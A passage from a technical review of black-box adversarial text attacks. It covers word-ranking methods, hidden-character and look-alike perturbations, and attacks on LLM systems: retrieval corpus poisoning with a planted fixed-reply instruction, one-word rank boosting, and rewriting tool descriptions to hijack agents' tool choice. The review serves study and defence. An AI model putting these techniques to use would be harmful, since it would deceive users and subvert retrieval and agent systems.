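| Yelp | 15 | 222 | 150 | 52.6% | 47.1% |
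| IMDB | 15 | 317 | 173 | 44.4% | 28.5% |
| News items | 15 | 125 | 127 | 37.1% | 35.3% |
| Yelp | None | 372 | 415 | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| IMDB | None | 578 | 746 | 96.1% | 95.1% |

On Yelp with the 15-word limit, BinarySelect used 32% fewer queries, and its success rate was about 5 points lower. On IMDB, it used 45% fewer queries, but the number of successful attacks fell by more than a third.

An attacker with plenty of texts to choose from might accept that loss because BinarySelect uses fewer queries per success. Dividing queries by success rate gives about 320 on Yelp with BinarySelect and 420 with leave-one-out, and about 610 and 710 on IMDB. An attacker who needs to change the label of one particular review has more reason to use leave-one-out.

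Without a limit on changed words, BinarySelect takes more queries than leave-one-out. A search that continues to the end tests every word and all the larger segments, which takes nearly 2n queries. Ghosh and Rusert also simulated an attacker who knew in advance how many words would have to be changed in each IMDB review and picked the method that would take fewer queries. Against DistilBERT, this attacker averaged 341 queries, compared with 407 for leave-one-out alone. Real attackers don't have this information. When Ghosh and Rusert used the classifier's initial confidence to choose the method instead, the average was at least 419 queries, more than for leave-one-out alone.

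### Learning the ranking from other texts

An attacker can also rank the words without querying the target at all. In *Explain2Attack*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) learn which words matter from a substitute domain, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on a classifier of film reviews. They train two networks together. A selector picks a fixed number of words from each review, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. The training objective is to maximize

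I(X_S ; Y),

the mutual information between the selected words X_S and the label Y, which measures how much the words reveal about the label. The attacker then discards the classifier and uses the selector's scores to rank the words of the film review. The substitution stage is similar to TextFooler's.

Against BERT on IMDB, this reduced the average number of queries from 980.5 to 873.5. BERT's accuracy was about the same after the attack, at 11.3% compared with 11.9% after TextFooler. But an IMDB review has 215 words on average, so skipping leave-one-out should have saved about 215 queries instead of 107. The learned ranking was probably less accurate, since the attack changed an average of 22 words per review, compared with 18.7 for TextFooler. The selector learns which words are sufficient to predict a label, and these may not be the words an attacker needs to replace to change it.

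The method saves fewer queries on shorter texts. On Amazon film reviews, which average 100 words, it saved 23 to 29 queries. On reviews of about 20 words, it saved three or four queries when attacking two older networks, but used two or three more when attacking BERT.

In a follow-up paper, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021) trained the selector on the target model's predictions. When the target labeled texts from the substitute domain, the average number of queries on IMDB fell from 402.5 to 345.6 for a convolutional network but rose from 440.2 to 652.7 for a recurrent one.

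They also tried training with the target's predictions on 5,000 of its own test reviews. This saved 19.9 queries per IMDB review on the convolutional network and none on the recurrent one. If each training review takes one query, the attacker has to attack about 250 reviews on the convolutional network to save as many queries as training used.

### Testing one of several similar substitutes

PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues, takes many queries because it tries every synonym of every word before making a change. Many of these synonyms produce nearly the same sentence, so the model will probably respond to them in nearly the same way. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, therefore group similar sentences and query the target with one from each group.

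They use locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar items the same short code. A sentence encoder first turns each altered text into a vector u. The attacker then draws a random vector r and computes one bit:

h(u) = 1 if r · u ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Five random vectors give a five-bit code, so a word's substitutes fall into at most 32 groups. Two sentence vectors at an angle θ get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π. If the angle is 10 degrees, all five bits match about 75% of the time. The attacker repeats the hashing 15 times and uses the round with the fewest groups.

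The target then scores one random sentence from each group. If Pᵢ is the largest drop in the original label's probability for word i, the word's final score is

scoreᵢ = αᵢ · Pᵢ,

where αᵢ is the attention that a separate model gives the word. Maheshwary and colleagues trained this model on different data from the target's, so computing αᵢ takes no queries.

On IMDB reviews with BERT, the method used 563 queries, while PWWS used 1,584 with the same synonyms. The method's success rate was slightly lower (96.4% vs. 97.5%), and it changed a larger share of the words (7.5% vs. 5.2%). With TextFooler's substitutes, the method used 750 queries, while TextFooler used 1,130. The gap was smaller on short entailment pairs, where the method used 100 queries and TextFooler used 113.

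Maheshwary and colleagues report that their method uses 75% fewer queries on average. That average includes comparisons with a genetic algorithm and with particle swarm optimization, which both evolve many altered texts at once. Particle swarm optimization used more than 81,000 queries per IMDB review, so these comparisons are little help in judging how the new method compares with leave-one-out.

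### Reusing the same words

All these methods start a new search for each text. An attacker who plans to alter many texts can instead look for words with a high average effect and reuse them. SP-Attack, presented in *Single Word Change Is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2025), changes a single word. According to the paper's 2024 version, a significant share of the adversarial examples from existing attacks already change only one word. BinarySelect's advantage is greatest in such cases, because the attacker needs to find only one position.

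BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so finding good words by brute force, trying every token at every position in 1,000 texts of 20 words, would take 600 million queries. An attacker would need a surrogate model or some way of narrowing the search. Once the attacker has a list of five words, trying all of them at every position in a new 20-word text takes at most 100 queries and requires no ranking. However, a word with a high average effect may have no effect in a particular text, and a word that suits one sentence may change the meaning of another.

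### Moving the cost into training

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported some of the lowest query counts so far. Their attack still ranks tokens by leave-one-out, but it uses a trained model to suggest better substitutes. Ranking takes few queries in short texts, so most of the possible savings there are in the substitution stage.

The model that suggests substitutes is a version of BERT that fills in masked words. During training, it replaces tokens at random positions, and the target scores the result. If C is the target's probability for the correct label, the reward is

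C(original text) − C(altered text).

Training uses reinforcement learning to make replacements with high rewards more likely, and it requires only the target model's scores, not its gradients. During the attack, the attacker tries up to 40 suggested replacements for each of the three tokens with the largest removal effects, and stops when the label changes.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on BERT classifiers for textual entailment and altered only the second sentence of each pair. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs from several genres, and its "mismatched" part contains genres not in the training data. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack and the average number of queries.

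| Dataset | RL-ATTACK | Same attack, untrained | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0%, 13 queries | 5.7%, 18 queries | 4.0%, 60 queries |
| MNLI, matched | 0.9%, 15 queries | 3.0%, 14 queries | 9.6%, 78 queries |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8%, 16 queries | 2.1%, 32 queries | 8.3%, 86 queries |

Accuracy fell to about 2% or lower with fewer than 20 queries on average. The untrained version reduced accuracy to between 2% and 6%, so training explains only part of the drop.

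The query counts leave out the queries used in training. Chen and colleagues argue that this matters little because they train against cheap models offline, but in these tests they trained the attacker against the same BERT classifiers that it later attacked. They don't report how many queries this took. Calculating a reward requires the target's score for both the original and the altered text. On SNLI, RL-ATTACK uses 47 fewer queries per sentence pair than TextFooler, so if training took 10,000 queries, the attacker would have to attack more than 200 pairs to offset them. Training could be a large part of the cost for an attacker who can reach the target only through a paid service.

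The attack also has looser rules than TextFooler. The full reward can include a term for similarity to the original text, but Chen and colleagues gave that term a weight of zero in the entailment tests. They also had no explicit rule to keep the text grammatical. In one of their examples, replacing a period with a letter changed BERT's answer, and a reader would probably see this as a typo. But replacing an important word in an entailment pair can change the correct answer. No human judges checked the altered pairs, so it is unclear how many of BERT's new answers were wrong.

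### Does ranking earn its cost?

Choosing positions at random is the simplest way to save ranking queries. Yoo and colleagues compared this option with other search methods, including a greedy search that tries every substitute at every position, keeps the best change and repeats. The number of queries in that greedy search grows with the square of the text's length, while the number needed to rank positions once and work down the list grows in proportion to the length.

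The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and the shares of changed words come from reviews where every search method succeeded.

| Search method | HowNet: success | Queries | Words changed | WordNet: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% |
| Deletion ranking | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
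| PWWS ranking | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% |
| Greedy search of all positions | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |

With HowNet's substitutes, deletion ranking took 85 more queries than random order and raised the success rate by almost 20 points. With WordNet's, it took 120 more queries and raised the success rate by less than half a point. In both cases it changed fewer words than random order, which makes an alteration harder to notice. The greedy search changed about half as many words as deletion ranking but needed 6 to 10 times as many queries.

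Deletion ranking uses one query per word before the first substitution, so an attacker with 100 queries can't finish ranking a 215-word review. Yoo and colleagues found that substituting words in random order did better at the smallest query budgets but fell behind deletion ranking as the budget grew. On SNLI's short sentence pairs, other search methods used the ranking queries more effectively.

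Maheshwary and colleagues also tested replacing words in random order, using PWWS's synonyms on IMDB reviews. This succeeded 90.5% of the time with 508 queries and changed 13.3% of the words. Their full ranking succeeded 96.4% of the time with 563 queries and changed 7.5%. With 55 more queries, the full ranking raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points and nearly halved the share of words changed.

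Their attack used 851 queries when it ranked by attention alone, far more than with random order. This is hard to explain, because ranking by attention should take no queries to the target, and it led to fewer changed words than random order. They say hashing saves queries by removing near-duplicates, but that doesn't explain the difference.

Choosing tokens at random reduced the success rate more in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, where Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a detector of machine-written text. Their attack succeeded on 96.6% of texts when a trained network chose the tokens and on 75.8% when the choice was random. Random choice took fewer queries, an average of 53 compared with 63, but altered more of the tokens, 9.5% compared with 7.3%.

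A limit on edits may help explain the loss. The attack could alter at most 30% of a text's tokens, so a random choice could run out of edits before reaching enough influential ones. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, an attack using random order could continue through the whole text. Even with the limit, random choice succeeded on three quarters of the texts, so many texts must have had several positions where a change would work.

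This experiment supports choosing positions carefully, but it didn't test leave-one-out. The network learned which tokens matter from the gradients of a surrogate model, with some guidance from the target's outputs, and the query counts don't include this training. The texts in the main dataset averaged 623 tokens, so just ranking the tokens by leave-one-out would have taken about ten times as many queries as the whole attack.

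## How is an influential token changed without people noticing?

Once an attacker has found a word that the model's output depends on, they have to change it in a way that alters the output without a reader noticing. Text can't be changed by imperceptibly small amounts, as an image can when a pixel is made slightly brighter. Brucker, in *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations*, points out that changing a single character or word can affect readability, grammar or meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable.

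Papers call many attacks on text "imperceptible", but they use the word in three senses. The altered text may look identical on screen, it may look different in a way that readers overlook, or readers may notice the new words but find the meaning unchanged. An alteration can succeed in one sense and fail in another. A misspelled word is easy to spot in a short review, but its meaning is usually still clear. Replacing "increase" with "decrease" in a long report may escape notice, but it reverses the meaning.

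How well an attacker has to hide a change depends on the attack's purpose. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who distribute illegal copies of documents. Readers may know that someone has altered the file, but they won't mind as long as the meaning is intact. Someone trying to get a plagiarized paper past a checker also needs the grammar to be correct.

### Replacing the whole word

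Replacing a word with a synonym can change a model's output while keeping the meaning the same for a reader, because the model learns separate associations for each word. Even changing a singular to a plural can be enough. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT classifier labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switches to positive when "films" replaces "film".

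Attackers can get synonyms from word vectors, as TextFooler does, or from a lexical database. They can also use a masked language model such as BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence. These suggestions tend to read smoothly because they depend on the surrounding words, but a word that fits can mean the opposite of the original. For example, "delicious" and "awful" both fit after "The food was". *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used BERT-ATTACK to alter research papers before language models reviewed them. In one sentence, the attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which is a different task.

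*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured how often such replacements change what readers understand. In the study, 378 people read texts from nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The rate was 85.9% for TextFooler but 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use masked language models, where guessing between two labels would give 50%. Many of the texts from BAE and CLARE may therefore not be adversarial examples, because a person would also read them differently.

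### Altering a few letters

Readers can correct most misspellings without effort, but a tokenizer matches text exactly against its vocabulary. If "superb" is a single token, swapping two of its letters produces a string that probably isn't in the vocabulary. The tokenizer then splits it into fragments, which may have little connection with praise in the model's training data.

An attacker can get a similar result without changing how the word looks. Computers store each character as a number, and letters from different alphabets can look alike but have different numbers. Some characters have a number but no visible shape. The table shows how a tokenizer might split three versions of one word. These splits are invented, and real ones depend on the tokenizer.

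| What the reader sees | What the text contains | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| superb | Six ordinary letters | "superb" |
| superb | A look-alike in place of the "e" | "sup", the look-alike, "rb" |
| superb | An invisible character in the middle | "sup", the invisible character, "erb" |

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that visual changes to characters affected people only mildly or not at all. Language models, however, had no built-in measure of how similar two characters look, which the paper describes as a blind spot. The problem remains with tokenizers that split words into fragments. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), a paper on detecting spoken keywords, notes that these tokenizers turn altered characters into different sequences of fragments, so the visual similarity is lost.

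Some tokenizers replace an unfamiliar character, or the whole word, with an "unknown" token. If the whole word becomes "unknown", a removal effect measured by replacing the word with that token predicts the result exactly, as it can for DeepWordBug's misspellings. Changing a letter can then lower the score more than a synonym would. But if the word splits into fragments, the model may still recover some of its meaning, so the removal effect only roughly predicts the result.

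Look-alike letters are also easier to find than good synonyms. *Pixel-KWS* defines only ten look-alike substitutions, but they can alter 67% of the characters in its test data, so most influential words should contain at least one letter that the attacker can replace.

An alteration that works on one model may fail on another because their tokenizers split the word differently. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, cite earlier research in which the tokenization scheme had the greatest influence on whether an adversarial example transferred to another model, more than the model's architecture or capacity.

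### Four ways to hide a change

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) systematically studies four types of alteration that readers can't see. They work because a model processes the stored characters, while a reader sees only what the computer displays.

| Type | What the reader sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | The original text | Extra "unknown" tokens, which may split a word into shorter ones |
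| Look-alikes | The original text, or nearly so | A rare token or an "unknown" token |
| Reorderings | The characters in the right order | The characters in a different order, plus control characters |
| Deletions | The original text | Extra characters, plus the commands that delete them on screen |

Reorderings use control characters that exist so that documents can mix languages written from left to right with languages written from right to left.

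Boucher and colleagues searched for changes using differential evolution instead of ranking the words by influence. This method starts with random sets of changes and repeatedly combines them, keeping new versions that do better. It can still find influential words. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same method to disrupt automated fact-checking and found that it often altered the words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs.

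In tests on eight systems, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, a single hidden change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could make most of the models useless. In a textual entailment task with three possible labels, five changes produced the label the attacker wanted in up to 80.0% of cases. About 33% would be expected without any changes, since one of the three target labels is the correct one. Attackers who saw only labels succeeded almost as often as those who saw probabilities, in up to 79.6% of cases.

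Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, which detected toxic comments, names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers discarded these characters or that the models had been trained on text containing them. A system can also remove many hidden characters before the text reaches the model.

Whether a change is invisible also depends on the device. If a font lacks a character, most systems display a visible placeholder symbol. Deletions usually disappear when someone copies and pastes the text, so the attacker has to send the stored characters directly. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, altered code using only look-alikes that are meant to have the same shape. They excluded characters that people merely tend to confuse, because that resemblance depends on the font and the reader.

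Whether a look-alike character goes unnoticed also depends on the writing system. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a paper on hiding watermarks in text, reports that some look-alikes for Bengali come from a related script that readers' fonts lack. Hidden changes can still work outside the laboratory. Salman and colleagues tested spam filters only with alterations that survived real delivery by SMS or RCS, a newer messaging standard.

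### Changing as few words as possible

When readers can see the changes, each extra one increases the risk of discovery. If a reader notices each altered word with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of k altered words is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If a reader has a 20% chance of noticing each altered word, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is 49% with three altered words and 89% with ten. Ranking the words first helps with concealment because it usually reduces the number of changes, as Yoo and colleagues' comparison with random order showed.

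Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers considered texts with more altered words more suspicious and less clear. But the number of altered words didn't affect how often readers gave the correct label. One possible reason is that readers tend to judge whether a review is positive from the same words that most influence a sentiment classifier. Replacing just one of these words can change the meaning. Hidden characters avoid this problem because the reader still sees the original word, and the attacker can add more of them without changing how the text looks.

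Even an attack that starts with the most influential words can make unnecessary changes. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the attacker replaces three words in turn. The probability falls to 0.82, then 0.61, then 0.35, which changes the label to negative. If the attacker restores the first word and the probability rises only to 0.43, the label stays negative, so two changes are enough. The attacker couldn't have known this before trying the third replacement. Testing whether each changed word can be restored takes one query per word.

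In *SCALA*, Sun, Brucker and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that replaces words with synonyms, then restores the original words where it can, using the model's confidence scores. They measure changes by Hamming distance, the number of positions where two texts differ. They report that the attack reduced accuracy more than seven earlier attacks did on five target models. Brucker adds that it consistently changed the smallest share of words and had the lowest rate of grammatical errors, including in tests on fine-tuned large language models.

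Sun and colleagues call the attack "imperceptible" because it changes few words, and they cite human evaluations in support. But the altered texts still look different from the originals, and changing few words doesn't guarantee that the substitutions preserve the meaning.

### What the usual rules miss

Most word-replacement attacks use automatic rules to reject bad substitutes. The TextAttack page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, lists typical rules for several attacks, including a minimum similarity between word vectors, a matching part of speech, and a limit on the number or share of words changed. Chiang and Lee (2022) examined four common substitution methods and found that a large fraction of the substitutes were ungrammatical or changed the sentence's meaning. The usual rules for meaning and grammar were "highly insufficient" to detect these substitutes.

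TextFooler uses word vectors that can miss differences in context, because a word has the same vector in every sentence, even if it has several senses. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "ride" with "motorbike", although the reviewer meant the experience of watching the film. The same attack changed "riveting" to "baffling", which reverses the compliment.

Requiring a replacement word to have the same part of speech as the original prevents some grammatical errors but does little to preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", where replacing "summer's" with "winter's" follows the rule but changes the meaning.

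Grammar checkers accept sentences that sound odd, such as "Gargantuan character interaction", which TextFooler produced from "Great character interaction". In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, LanguageTool, a widely used checker, found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants reported errors in 38.9%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammatical errors don't make readers more suspicious, but they may have swapped the two groups when reading their results. They report that participants suspected 44.6% of the texts with errors and 73.0% of those without. However, the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant it had no errors. If "yes" means the same in the results table, participants suspected 73.0% of the texts with errors and 44.6% of those without, which would be less surprising.

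Attackers can also compare whole sentences, but the scores may not match a reader's judgment. Lin and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words. On average, sentences altered by TextFooler scored 0.989 and those altered by BERT-ATTACK 0.983, slightly above the 0.982 for DeepWordBug's misspellings. But a reader can often correct a misspelling, while BERT-ATTACK replaced "implicit" with its opposite. Misspellings also change the tokens the scoring model receives, so a misspelled sentence's score may overstate the change in meaning.

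A limit on the share of words an attacker can change doesn't limit how much the meaning changes. In a 20-word sentence, a 5% limit still allows the attacker to replace the one word that determines whether the sentence is praise or criticism.

### Testing the claims with readers

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced a genetic attack and reported that people found the altered texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues consider "similar" too vague, because texts that differ by only a few words can mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the minimum for a valid example. The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler averaged 3.28.

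Other tests also showed that both attacks often broke the rules they were supposed to follow. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. When judges had to decide whether short film reviews were real or altered by TextFooler, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentences, and used LanguageTool to reject substitutions that introduced errors. The table shows the results against BERT.

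| Dataset | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules | Meaning score, original rules | Meaning score, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The stricter rules brought the meaning scores close to 4 or above, and judges identified altered film reviews only 58.8% of the time. But the success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Most of this drop came from the rule on word vectors. Removing that rule raised the success rate to between 53% and 87% on the three datasets, while removing the grammar checker raised it by about one percentage point or less.

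This agrees with Wang and colleagues' retest of TextFooler under stricter rules. Similarity scores measure meaning imperfectly, so the strict rules probably also rejected some good synonyms, and a more careful attacker might succeed more often than these rates suggest.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that, across word-replacement attacks, participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. In the texts they suspected, they identified 45.3% of the altered words. But the questionnaire explained in advance what computer-altered text was, so participants were probably more alert than ordinary readers. The texts also had at most 50 words, which made them easy to examine closely.

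Many papers rely on much smaller groups of judges. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four evaluators to check its altered texts. *The Silent Saboteur* (2025), which attacks systems that retrieve documents before answering a question, used three annotators to judge 66 successful attacks. The annotators considered the systems' reasoning natural in 90% of the judgments for factual questions and 97% for questions about opinions. Two cruder attacks had also succeeded in all 66 cases, so these cases may not represent the attack's results overall.

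In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 participants were given a summary of the events and rated how realistic deceptive statements were. They found the altered versions as realistic as the originals. This suggests that the alterations preserved the main content, but participants didn't have to identify the altered statements.

Lin and colleagues tested whether 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field could find alterations in much longer texts. In one task, the students saw an original paper and an altered paper and had to pick the altered one. In another, they knew which attack had been used on a paper and had to find an altered paragraph. The attacks included PuncAttack, which inserts punctuation into words, and StyleAdv, which rewrites sentences in a biblical style.

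| Attack | Picked the altered paper | Couldn't tell which paper | Found an altered paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 62% | 55% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| TextFooler | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 50% | 72% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | 73% | 24% | 21% |

The accuracy figures appear to exclude participants who couldn't tell, since the first two columns often add up to more than 100%. If each person judged one pair per attack, the 50% accuracy for BERT-ATTACK is based on only eight or nine answers. The stronger evidence that changes go unnoticed is that 72% of participants couldn't tell which paper BERT-ATTACK had altered, and that participants rarely found the altered paragraph even when they knew there was one.

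Misspellings were much easier to find once readers knew what to look for. Word replacements were harder to find in these papers than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' short reviews, probably in part because a long technical paper has too many unfamiliar words for a reader to examine each one. But participants didn't have to judge whether the altered papers kept their meaning, and the change from "implicit" to "explicit" shows that a replacement can be hard to notice and still change the meaning.

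## How well do these attacks work on current language models and the systems built on them?

Most of the success rates reported so far come from attacks on BERT and other small classifiers. Newer systems give an attacker more text to alter, such as the documents a chatbot searches before it answers or the descriptions an AI agent reads to choose a tool. Several studies attack these systems, but few measure how much each token influences the target. Some estimate influence from word frequency or grammar, and others alter every character.

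### Planting passages in a document collection

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever finds passages relevant to a question, and the system gives them to a language model along with the question. The retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with the question's vector. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds to the collection passages that the retriever will pick for many different questions.

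Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, present an attack of this kind called DIGA. If qᵢ is the vector of question i and a is the vector of the planted passage, the average dot product over n questions is

(1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ · a) = [(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ] · a.

The attacker therefore only has to match the average of the question vectors. To plant several passages, DIGA sorts the questions into groups and creates one passage to match each group's average.

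The attack relies on two properties of retrievers: word order makes little difference to the vector, and a few words account for most of the similarity. For example, deleting "animal" or "fastest" from "Which animal is the fastest?" lowers the similarity much more than deleting "is" or "the". Measuring these removal effects across a large collection would be slow, so DIGA instead uses TF-IDF, a standard score that is high for words frequent in one document and rare in the others. Wang and colleagues report that it agrees well with leave-one-out. But TF-IDF depends only on the documents, so it ranks the words the same way for every retriever.

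DIGA starts with 100 passages made mostly of high-scoring tokens, then combines and mutates them for 200 generations. The chance of replacing token i is

P = min[τ · (C − sᵢ)/Z + γ, 1],

where sᵢ is the token's score, C is the highest score and Z is the average of C − sᵢ. The published settings are τ = 1.05 and γ = 0.05. For a token of average importance, (C − sᵢ)/Z is 1, so the formula gives 1.10, which the cap reduces to 1. With these settings, each mutation would replace every token of average or lower importance.

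The table shows how often GTR, a retriever from 2022, ranked at least one of 50 planted passages in its top 20 results for a question. Vec2Text is a black-box method that needs a separately trained model to turn vectors back into text. The HotFlip attack uses the retriever's gradients.

| Collection | Passages in collection | DIGA | Vec2Text | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 3,600 | 44.3% | 38.7% | 71.2% |
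| SciDocs (science) | 25,000 | 20.3% | 26.5% | 14.3% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,000 | 14.3% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
| Natural Questions (general) | 2.68 million | 5.2% | 4.3% | 9.6% |

DIGA's success rate falls as the collection grows. The 50 passages make up more than 1% of NFCorpus, so we can't infer much from the 44.3% about an attack on a large search index. Wang and colleagues write that DIGA consistently outperforms Vec2Text, but their own results on SciDocs contradict this. They also ran HotFlip for 500 steps instead of the usual 5,000 to save time, which may have weakened it.

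Starting from influential tokens instead of random ones raised DIGA's success rate on NFCorpus from 15.4% to 44.3%. But passages built for the retriever GTR hardly worked on other retrievers, reaching the top 20 for 7.3% of questions with ANCE and 0.4% with DPR.

DIGA needs no gradients, but it scores each candidate passage by its vector, which an ordinary search page doesn't return. The attacker also needs a sample of users' questions. The resulting passages are strings of loosely related words rather than modified versions of an original text, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

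Wang and colleagues used the influential tokens to get the passages retrieved, and changed the language model's answer by adding an instruction to give a fixed reply. GPT-3.5 gave that reply to 51% of questions when the system retrieved five passages and 67% when it retrieved ten.

### Raising a document's rank with one word

Many search systems first collect candidate documents with a simple keyword method, then rank them with a neural model. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to raise a document's rank by changing a single word. They took the word whose vector is closest to the average of the query words' vectors and put it into the document.

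The attack then chooses where to put the word. The simplest version inserts it at the start of the document, and another replaces the most similar word in the document with it. Neither version measures any influence on the ranking model. A third version uses gradients to find the 20 most influential positions, tries the word at each and keeps the best result.

| Version | BERT ranker | monoT5 ranker |
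|---|---|---|
| Insert at the start | 56.6% | 57.5% |
| Replace the most similar word | 38.1% | 53.8% |
| Insert at the best of 20 influential positions | 91.0% | 65.2% |

These are the shares of documents that moved up by at least one place for one set of test queries. The average gain with the BERT ranker was 8 places for insertion at the start and 13 for the gradient version. Documents ranked between about 40 and 80 were the easiest to move.

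The gap between 57% and 91% may overstate the value of gradients, because the gradient version tries 20 positions while the others try only one. An attacker who sees the ranking scores could try 20 positions without gradients, but Karmakar and colleagues leave black-box versions of this method to future work.

### Getting an agent to choose a tool

An AI agent often has several tools that could handle a request, and chooses between them by reading their descriptions. Someone who offers a tool can edit its description to make the agent choose it more often. *SEEM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this with leave-one-out, which removes each word in turn and measures how the probability that the model chooses the tool changes.

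The attacker wants to raise the probability that the agent chooses the tool, so words with negative effects are useful too, because deleting them raises it. Deletion is one of SEEM's permitted edits, and for that edit the removal effect equals the effect of the attack. SEEM can also swap neighboring words, substitute synonyms and insert similar words. After changing whole words, it alters characters, again starting with the most influential words.

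If the model doesn't return probabilities, SEEM repeats the choice with and without the word and counts how often the winner changes. Chen and colleagues don't report which models needed this method or how many repetitions they used.

The table shows how often language models chose the target tool for questions from ScienceQA, a set of science questions.

| Model | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
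| Vicuna 7B | 5.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.9% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 42.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 29.9% |

The attack almost completely controlled the choices of two small open-weight models, but raised the rate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by only 8 or 9 percentage points. The paper's text reports a 124% increase for GPT-3.5, but the increase calculated from its table is 24%.

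Even the smaller increases may not carry over to new questions. Chen and colleagues define the usage rate over the questions available during the attack, so the attacker may have tuned and scored the description on the same questions. They also don't compare their word ranking with a random order, so it's unclear how much of the increase comes from finding influential words. To test whether any rewording would work, they had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions, which raised the rate only slightly for Vicuna and Llama 3 and lowered it for GPT-3.5.

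Some agents use a retriever to shortlist tools. SEEM can make a tool outrank similar ones, but it can't make an agent use the tool for everything. With Ada, an OpenAI embedding model, the attack raised the share of relevant requests for which the target tool ranked first from 12.9% to 59.1%. When the tool competed for every request, the share rose from zero to only 0.27%. The paper's 650-fold increase in the tool's chance of reaching Ada's top three is a rise from 0.0008% to 0.52%.

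Descriptions altered for one model sometimes worked on another. Those altered for GPT-3.5 raised Llama 3's rate from 34.9% to 54.2%. But descriptions altered for Vicuna or Llama 3 slightly lowered GPT-3.5's rate, so an attacker couldn't have used these small models as surrogates for GPT-3.5.

### Changing the words of a question

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on question answering called Adaptive Greedy Binary Search. It masks verbs and plural nouns whichever model it is attacking, without measuring their influence, and uses BERT to list up to 13,000 candidate replacements in order of likelihood.

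The search starts in the middle of the list. At the end of each clause, it compares the altered text with the original. If their similarity is below 0.80, it moves 50 places toward the likelier words. If the similarity is above 0.80, it moves 50 places the other way, because the text may be too close to the original to change the answer. The step size is fixed, unlike in a standard binary search, which halves the range each time.

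The attack cut GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 47.5% to 15.0% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 27.5% to 2.5%, which are success rates of 68% and 91%. It was less effective on questions with text answers. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 43.5%.

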